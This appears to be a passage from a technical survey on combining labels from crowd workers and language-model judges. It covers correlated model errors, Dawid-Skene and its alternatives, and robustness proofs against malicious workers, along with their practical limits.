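Workers who paste in answers from the same language model have the same effect as duplicate accounts, even if they don't coordinate. Suppose three such workers replace the duplicates in the seven-account example, and the model they copy is right 90% of the time. Dawid-Skene again follows them on every item, so the consensus is also right 90% of the time. Seven independent workers who are each right 80% of the time would reach 97% by majority vote. Copying therefore makes the consensus worse, even though the copied answers are more accurate than the independent ones. Filtering out inaccurate workers would not help, because the three who copy are the most accurate.

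Using different models reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. For 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

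Shared errors also affect models used as judges. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a mistake that the judge also made counted as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A test that treats matching mistakes as proof of collusion would flag many of these models.

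### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* workers' errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, their votes are worth about as much as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025, on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

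On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

The table gives the share of correct answers on four datasets. The task in the first two is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in the third which of two explanations is more plausible, and in the fourth which of two responses is better. The last column is Kohli's prediction for models that are equally accurate but err independently.

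| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single model | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene helped on one dataset and hurt on another, and the differences were small compared with the gap to independent models. A requester without known answers could not switch to the best single model, because they would not know which one it was.

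Human panels did better in Kohli's comparison, with ten labels equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli estimated this by drawing labels from the pooled answers of 100 people per item, as if the people were interchangeable. That procedure cannot detect a group of people who share the same mistakes across many items.

Choosing models from different families might seem an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the benefit can be small. If two models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a share

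*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

of the false claims. Suppose each accepts 20%. Independent errors would coincide on 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 still gives 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those average correlations within and across families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Shared acceptance of false claims was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of classifier, it was slightly higher across families than within them. Using more accurate models could reduce shared errors more than switching to a different family, as long as the models' errors did not also become more correlated.

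Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no known answers. It presents models with pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, and an attacker could easily keep their lies consistent in this way.

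### Putting the dependence into the model

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) drops the independence assumption. Its model has a term for each judge and a term for each pair of judges. The pair term describes how much more or less often the two vote "yes" together than their separate terms would imply, and it can differ depending on whether an item's true answer is "yes" or "no". The log-odds that the true answer is "yes" then depend on which judges agreed as well as how many, so the method can discount agreement that adds little new evidence.

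They prove that a method which ignores such links can keep getting the same share of items wrong however many judges the requester adds. In one of their cases, every judge is better than chance. The votes lean moderately towards "no" when the true answer is "no". When it is "yes", nearly all the judges vote together, usually for "yes" but sometimes for "no". A rule that assumes independence treats a near-unanimous "no" vote as overwhelming evidence for "no", so it gets those true-"yes" items wrong. With many judges, a rule that answers "yes" to any near-unanimous vote, whatever its direction, and "no" otherwise gets almost everything right. Real judges are unlikely to behave so neatly, but the case shows that knowing each judge's error rate accurately is not enough to combine their votes well.

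In tests with six language models and no known answers for fitting, the new model was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed independence. It was right on 90% of items about whether a passage answers a question (compared with 82% for the vote), 79% of items about toxic comments (compared with 72%) and 68% of items about errors in summaries (compared with 61%).

The approach suits a small fixed panel better than a crowd. Six judges form 15 pairs, so the full model has 30 pair terms. The 177 workers in the web search data form 15,576 pairs, so the model would need 31,152 pair terms, about twice the number of answers in the dataset.

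### When Dawid-Skene falls behind a plain mean

Even without shared errors, Dawid-Skene's 20 free probabilities per judge on a five-point scale can be too many to estimate from a small set of ratings. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces the number to five by using the order of the scale. Each item has a hidden quality θ, and a judge gives it a rating of at least *k* with probability σ(αθ − β), where σ is the logistic function. The reliability α measures how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality. Each step on the scale has its own threshold β, which is lower for a lenient judge. *AGORA* estimates all of these with EM and also uses correlations between qualities such as coherence and relevance.

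Ahn drew 100 panels of five judges from ten language models and compared their combined ratings with human ratings. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets of ratings put the items in the same order.

| Dataset | Items used | Mean | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
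| Dialogue responses | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| Dialogue responses | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, Dawid-Skene did worse than the plain mean on all three datasets. Five judges who rate 50 items on a five-point scale give 250 ratings, from which Dawid-Skene has to estimate 100 probabilities for the judges alone. On the full datasets, Dawid-Skene did better than the mean, and AGORA's lead over Dawid-Skene was small, especially on translations.

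AGORA still assumes that judges err independently once the item's quality is known. In panels with two models from the same family, it beat the mean in 96% of cases, but the mean does not correct for shared errors either. Ahn acknowledges that any bias that all the judges share remains in the result. The model also requires α to be positive, so it can nearly ignore a judge who rates good items low but cannot reverse that judge's ratings.

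*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used Dawid-Skene with even fewer judges, merging the labels that two language models gave to about 35,000 code comments. With six possible labels, two judges' answers provide at most 35 independent frequencies, while Dawid-Skene has 65 free parameters. Many different error rates therefore fit equally well, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which language model to believe when the two disagree, or to detect a mistake they both make.

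### Paying evaluators who may be malicious

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) considers a network in which anyone can run a language model for payment. Other participants run small evaluator models that score each output from 0 to 10, and the combined score determines the payment. Some evaluators may be malicious.

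Tian and colleagues tested five evaluators on 2,000 outputs and compared their combined scores with a measure of word overlap between each output and a reference answer. The mean score correlated with this measure at 0.58, and the median at 0.75. None of the evaluators was malicious, but one evaluator's scores correlated at −0.49, and the median limited their influence. The evaluators could see the reference answer when scoring each output, but a working network would not have one.

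They also tried weights that change over time. After each job, an evaluator's weight rises if its score is within five points of the consensus and falls if it is further away. Typical evaluators were one or two points away, so nearly everyone's weight could rise to the maximum. Under attack, this method gave almost the same results as the plain mean. Beskorovainyi's additive rule had a similar flaw.

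The median helped against random noise and occasional manipulation, but not against a malicious majority. When 80% of the evaluators were malicious and lowered every score, average payments to the participants running the language models fell by 57% under the median and 52% under the mean.

Tian and colleagues leave duplicate identities to future work, although their payment rule would reward a party for using them. The network normally samples three evaluators per job and pays each one more the closer its score is to the consensus, which is the median score. If two of the three belong to the same party and submit the same score, that score is the median whatever the third evaluator submits, and both accounts earn the maximum payment for agreement.

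## What can be proved when some workers may do anything

Experiments test a defence only against particular attacks, and an attacker can try others. A worst-case guarantee covers every strategy malicious workers might follow, including ones nobody has thought of. A requester can use such a guarantee only if it specifies how many workers may be malicious, what they can see, what it assumes about the honest workers, how many answers the method needs and how much error can remain.

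The attacker's knowledge alone can change the result. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) compares two models of malicious voters on a panel. In the weaker model, each voter is equally likely to be malicious, regardless of how they would otherwise have voted. If honest voters are correct 80% of the time and 20% of voters are malicious, a vote is correct with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. In the stronger model, the attacker chooses which 20% of the votes to replace and replaces only correct ones, which leaves 60% of votes correct. A majority of 11 votes is then correct 75% of the time, compared with 83% in the weaker model.

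### Two camps that contradict each other

Suppose ten workers label 100 yes/no items. Five of them agree with each other on every item, and so do the other five, but the two groups disagree on 30 items. Either group could be honest and always right, while the other lies on those 30 items. The requester receives the same thousand answers in both cases, so any method that uses only the answers outputs the same labels. Each disputed label is wrong in one of the two cases, so the method gets at least 15 items wrong in at least one case. Collecting more items doesn't help, because the groups can keep disagreeing in the same way.

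The problem remains when honest workers make random mistakes, because malicious workers can imitate those too. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe dishonest workers who behave like reliable ones, except that they shuffle the items at random and rate each one as if it were another. If at least half of the workers do this, it is impossible to tell which group is reliable without outside information.

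Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, constructed a case in which exactly half of the workers err independently, each with the same accuracy on every item. Two different sets of error rates are consistent with how often the workers agree, and each set implies that a different half is independent. In both, every worker is right more than half the time, so ruling out workers who are worse than chance does not identify the independent half.

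Even a malicious minority can make a question unanswerable if the honest workers are not all measuring the same thing. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves this for sites that send statistical estimates to a central server. The same argument applies to three thermometers on different streets that read 10, 20 and 30 degrees. The requester wants the average of the honest readings but knows only that one reading is false and the other two are exact. The average is 15 if the 30 is false and 25 if the 10 is false. A guarantee therefore has to assume that honest workers share a common truth, which is doubtful for preference labels.

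### The agreement matrix

Several of the proofs rely on the same pattern in pairwise agreement as the spectral start for Dawid-Skene. A worker's skill is defined as 2*w* − 1, where *w* is the worker's accuracy on yes/no items. If two independent workers agree at rate *a*, then 2*a* − 1 is the product of their skills. The products for all pairs form a rank-one matrix, in which one number per worker determines every entry.

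In the table below, A, B, C and D are honest and have accuracies of 90%, 80%, 75% and 70%, so their skills are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. M is malicious and copies A's answers but reverses a tenth of them, chosen without regard to anyone's mistakes.

| | A | B | C | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 | **0.80** |
| B | 0.48 | – | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | – | 0.20 | 0.32 |
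| D | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | – | 0.26 |
| M | **0.80** | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | – |

M is right on 82% of items, so M's skill is 0.64. M's entries with B, C and D fit the pattern, but the entry with A is 0.80 instead of 0.51 because M repeats A's mistakes. The entries among the four honest workers are the same as they would be without M, because malicious workers can change only their own rows and columns. In Dawid-Skene, by contrast, a successful lie changes the consensus and therefore every worker's record.

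*Entry-Specific Matrix Estimation under Arbitrary Sampling Patterns* (2024) notes that in a common model of preferences, the odds that people choose one option over another also form a rank-one matrix.

### One trusted rater

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) considers a website that uses its visitors' votes to find abusive posts. It codes good posts and up-votes as +1, and bad posts and down-votes as −1. A rater's expected vote on a post is then the post's quality times the rater's skill, so the table of expected votes has rank one. The algorithm computes the strongest pattern in the actual votes (the top eigenvector of a matrix that compares posts with each other) and takes the sign of each entry as that post's quality.

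The same pattern with every sign reversed fits equally well. To choose between the two, the program compares them with the votes of one trusted rater, who only has to be right more than half the time. Suppose *n* honest raters and *b* malicious ones vote on all of *T* posts. With probability at least 1 − η, the share of wrong labels is at most

6√(ln *n* · ln(4/η) / (*c*κ*n*)) + 2/(κ*T*) + 6*b*/(κ*n*)

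where κ is the honest raters' average squared skill and *c* is a constant that the proof does not specify. The first two terms shrink as the numbers of raters and posts grow. The third limits the damage from malicious raters, even if they collude and see every honest vote.

The third term is large even for small attacks. If honest raters are right 80% of the time, κ is 0.36, and one malicious rater for every 100 honest ones can add as much as 17 percentage points to the error rate. At three per hundred, the bound allows 50% errors, which is no better than tossing a coin. Ghosh and co-authors describe the method as tolerating a small constant fraction of malicious raters, and for ordinary crowds the fraction they prove it can tolerate is very small.

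They also analyse raters who vote honestly on everything else and lie about a single post. The program estimates each rater's accuracy from earlier posts and takes a weighted vote on the new one. The chance of error provably falls towards zero as the crowd grows if there are fewer than about 12 malicious raters per 100 honest ones. This figure applies when honest raters are right 80% of the time, the estimates are nearly exact and nobody's accuracy exceeds 95%.

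### Almost half of the workers

Kleindessner and Awasthi need no trusted rater, but they assume that at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* workers are honest. With 100 workers, up to 48 may be malicious. Honest workers must be right more than half the time and equally accurate on every item.

Let ε be a worker's chance of error, which for a malicious worker can vary from item to item. For any two workers,

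2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (product of their skills) + 4 × (covariance of their ε)

The covariance measures whether the two workers tend to be error-prone on the same items. An honest worker's ε is the same on every item, so its covariance with anyone else's is zero. Malicious workers can therefore disturb only the entries for pairs of malicious workers. This holds because the proof assumes that malicious workers may coordinate by item but that their answers don't depend on honest workers' answers. M, who copied A, would violate that assumption.

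The program picks three workers, treats them as honest and solves for their skills. It uses these to calculate everyone else's error rate and all the covariances. It then checks whether enough workers have error rates better than chance and covariances near zero. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that with exact agreement rates, at most one solution passes this check. About one in eight random triples contains only honest workers, so 35 random triples have a 99% chance of including at least one.

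The drawback is that the guarantee improves slowly with more data. If the measured agreement rates are off by at most δ, the bound on the error in each worker's estimated error rate is proportional to the fourth root of δ. Halving that bound requires agreement rates that are 16 times as precise, which takes 256 times as many shared items.

### Discarding extreme ratios

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) lets malicious workers base their answers on those of honest workers, so every entry in a malicious worker's row and column may be false. To estimate A's skill, the paper's program divides each entry in A's row by the current estimate of the other worker's skill. If those estimates are right, B, C and D each give 0.8, while M gives 0.80/0.64 = 1.25. The plain average of these four values is 0.91, which would put A's accuracy at 96%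 instead of 90%.

The program instead takes a trimmed mean, leaving out the *F* highest and *F* lowest ratios. *F* is the largest number of malicious workers that the requester expects among those compared with any one worker. With *F* = 1, the estimate for A is 0.8. A false ratio that remains after trimming must lie between honest ones, so it can do little harm.

For this to work in every case, workers must be compared with enough others. The matrix can be drawn as a graph, with a point for every row and every column and a link for every entry that the requester can measure. Of any two groups with no points in common, at least one must contain a point with at least 2*F* + 1 links leading out of its group. Otherwise the method could discard as extreme all the values each group receives from the other, and the two groups would end up with different skill estimates. The five workers in the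 example are too few to meet this condition. In a large crowd where every pair of workers has labelled enough of the same items, the condition holds for *F* up to just under a quarter of the workers.

Sparse assignment is harder because some workers will by chance have so few comparisons that discarding 2*F* of them leaves nothing to average. Ma and Olshevsky conclude that if the requester compares random pairs in this way, the tolerable share of malicious workers shrinks as the crowd grows, roughly as 1/(2 ln ln *n*). The share falls so slowly that it is still about 16% for ten billion workers, but this figure is a rough guide for real crowds because the theorem describes the limit of ever larger ones.

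In experiments, the method did better than this. Ma and Olshevsky corrupted randomly chosen workers in 17 public datasets, and their method had the lowest error on 16. On five large ones, it was the only method that still worked when about half of the workers were corrupted. The exception was a dataset whose ordinary workers seemed unreliable. Some other methods did better on the data without planted attackers, so the filter can reduce accuracy when nobody attacks.

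### A malicious majority

Steinhardt and colleagues allow most of the raters to be malicious if the requester rates some items personally. The task is to pick the best items from a large collection, such as the best tenth of a set of translations. Reliable raters must make errors independently and tend to rank items as the requester would, but some may be harsher than others, and some items may be harder to judge.

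Reliable raters should have nearly the same list of best items, so they form one large group. If a quarter of the raters are reliable, there can be at most four separate groups of that size. The requester can find the right one by checking each group's list against a few ratings of their own.

Two raters seldom rate the same items, so the program can't sort raters by comparing them directly. Instead, it fills in a complete list of best items for every rater, matching their ratings while keeping the lists as a whole close to a few common patterns. Every list must have the same length, because otherwise a spammer who rated half of the items highly would have more influence than honest raters who found only a tenth of them good. The program then scores each list against the requester's ratings and combines the best-scoring ones.

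Suppose there are as many workers as items, a share ρ of the workers are reliable, and the requester wants to select a share τ of the items, whose quality is scored from 0 to 1. If each worker rates on the order of 1/(ρ³τε⁴) items and the requester rates on the order of ln(1/(ρτε))/(τε²), then with 99% probability the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the best possible selection. Neither number of ratings grows with the number of items.

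The requester's ratings can be noisy. The requester makes them after the workers have finished, so an attacker cannot prepare for them. Unlike known-answer questions, these ratings also help judge workers who never rated the same items, because every rater has a completed list.

Later theory generalizes this idea. When most of the data may be false, a program can output a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is near the truth, and then use a few trusted data points to choose one. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, which also limited the accuracy of the final answer, and studies how accurate the list can be. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) considers the case where each user supplies a small batch of data, such as ratings of a few films, and most users may be unreliable.

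Experiments in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) also suggest that a few trusted answers are best used to choose between candidates. The workers were 13 AI agents, none of them planted attackers. Fixing the correct answers to between 1% and 20% of the questions changed accuracy on the rest by at most two percentage points. On one of the four question sets, the agent that did best on five labelled questions was more accurate than the paper's own methods for combining answers without labels. On another set, this took 20 labelled questions.

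### Do the proofs cover disguised workers?

These theorems all hold even when malicious workers have good records, so workers cannot invalidate the guarantees just by appearing honest. How much protection each theorem gives depends on which quantity its proof bounds.

| Result | Malicious workers allowed | What they may see | Outside information | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | a few per hundred honest raters | every honest vote | one rater who is right more than half the time | share of wrong labels |
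| Steinhardt and colleagues | a majority | every worker's ratings, but not the requester's | the requester's ratings of some items | average quality of the selected items |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | up to *n*/2 − 2 | the items, but not honest answers | none | error in every worker's estimated accuracy |
| Ma and Olshevsky | at most *F* among those compared with any worker | every honest answer | none | error in honest workers' estimated skills |

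The limits in the first two rows hold for any attack, but they cap only the total damage, so an attacker can still target particular items. If the requester selects 1,000 items and ε is 0.1, an attacker could replace up to 100 perfect items with worthless ones of their choice. Only the separate result of Ghosh and colleagues on a single post protects a particular item.

The other two theorems concern estimates of workers. As with known-answer tests, even a correct estimate can give a disguised worker more weight than an honest one. Kleindessner and Awasthi suggest ignoring workers whose errors vary together. This would remove colluders, but not a malicious worker acting alone, whose errors don't vary with anyone else's.

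An attacker who sees the honest answers can also inflate their own estimated accuracy. Suppose five honest workers answer each item and each is right 80% of the time. If the attacker lies on a random 15% of items and is right on the rest, the attacker agrees with each honest worker 71% of the time, which correctly implies an accuracy of 85%. If the attacker tells the same number of lies, but only on items where the honest workers split three to two in favour of the right answer, two honest workers agree with each lie. The agreement rate rises to 77%, which implies an accuracy of 95%. Kleindessner and Awasthi's assumptions rule this attack out. Ma and Olshevsky's allow it, but their theorem covers only the accuracy estimates for honest workers.

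*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far a dishonest evaluator can be from the truth while keeping the same weight as a truthful one. Its method scores evaluators by their distance from a reference signal, which is itself σ from the truth on average. A truthful evaluator is therefore σ from the reference on average. A dishonest evaluator must stay as close to the reference to keep the same weight, so it can be at most 2σ from the truth on average. The paper concludes that such an evaluator is effectively non-adversarial.

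That conclusion is too strong, because the bound applies to an average. With σ = 5 points, an evaluator who can predict the reference could match it on nine answers out of ten and be 50 points away on the tenth. Small shifts by many evaluators in the same direction could also add up, as with false values disguised as privacy noise.

### Constants, shared items and difficulty

The proofs would require far more raters than a real labelling job has. For example, with 1,000 honest raters who are right 80% of the time and vote on every post, the bound for one trusted rater would guarantee nothing if the unspecified constant *c* were 1 and η were 5%. Its first term alone would allow 174% errors. Reducing that term to 10% would take about 580,000 raters. In simulations, Ghosh and colleagues found high accuracy with much smaller crowds.

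The theorem for a malicious majority has the same problem. If 40% of raters are reliable and the requester wants the best tenth of the items with ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 1.6 million ratings by each worker and 5,500 by the requester, before multiplying by unknown constants. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per worker is probably higher than necessary. They find it tempting to hope for a formula that would reduce it to about 900, but they have not proved it.

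Proofs based on agreement also need pairs of workers to share many items. Kleindessner and Awasthi's formula requires about 2,600 shared items per pair to measure every agreement rate among 100 workers to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If items were assigned at random, a typical pair would share two or three in the product data and about 36 in the smile photographs. Ghosh and colleagues' method can handle missing votes, but its bound for the case with no malicious raters becomes ten times as large if each rater votes on a tenth of the posts.

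Uneven difficulty is a more basic problem, because more data does not remove it. Suppose that half of the items are easy, so every honest worker gets them right, and half are so hard that everyone guesses. Each honest worker is right 75% of the time and has a skill of 0.5. Two such workers agree on all the easy items and half of the hard ones, or 75% overall, so their entry in the matrix is 0.50. If all items were equally difficult, two workers with the same skill would agree on only 62.5% of them, and the entry would be 0.25.

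Under Kleindessner and Awasthi's model, the extra agreement would mean that the honest workers' errors are correlated, so none of these workers would meet the model's definition of honest. Ma and Olshevsky's method would still fit the matrix, which remains rank-one, but it would estimate everyone's skill as 0.71, which corresponds to an accuracy of 85% instead of 75%. On the hard items, the honest votes are random guesses that often nearly cancel out, so a few malicious workers who vote together can decide the label.
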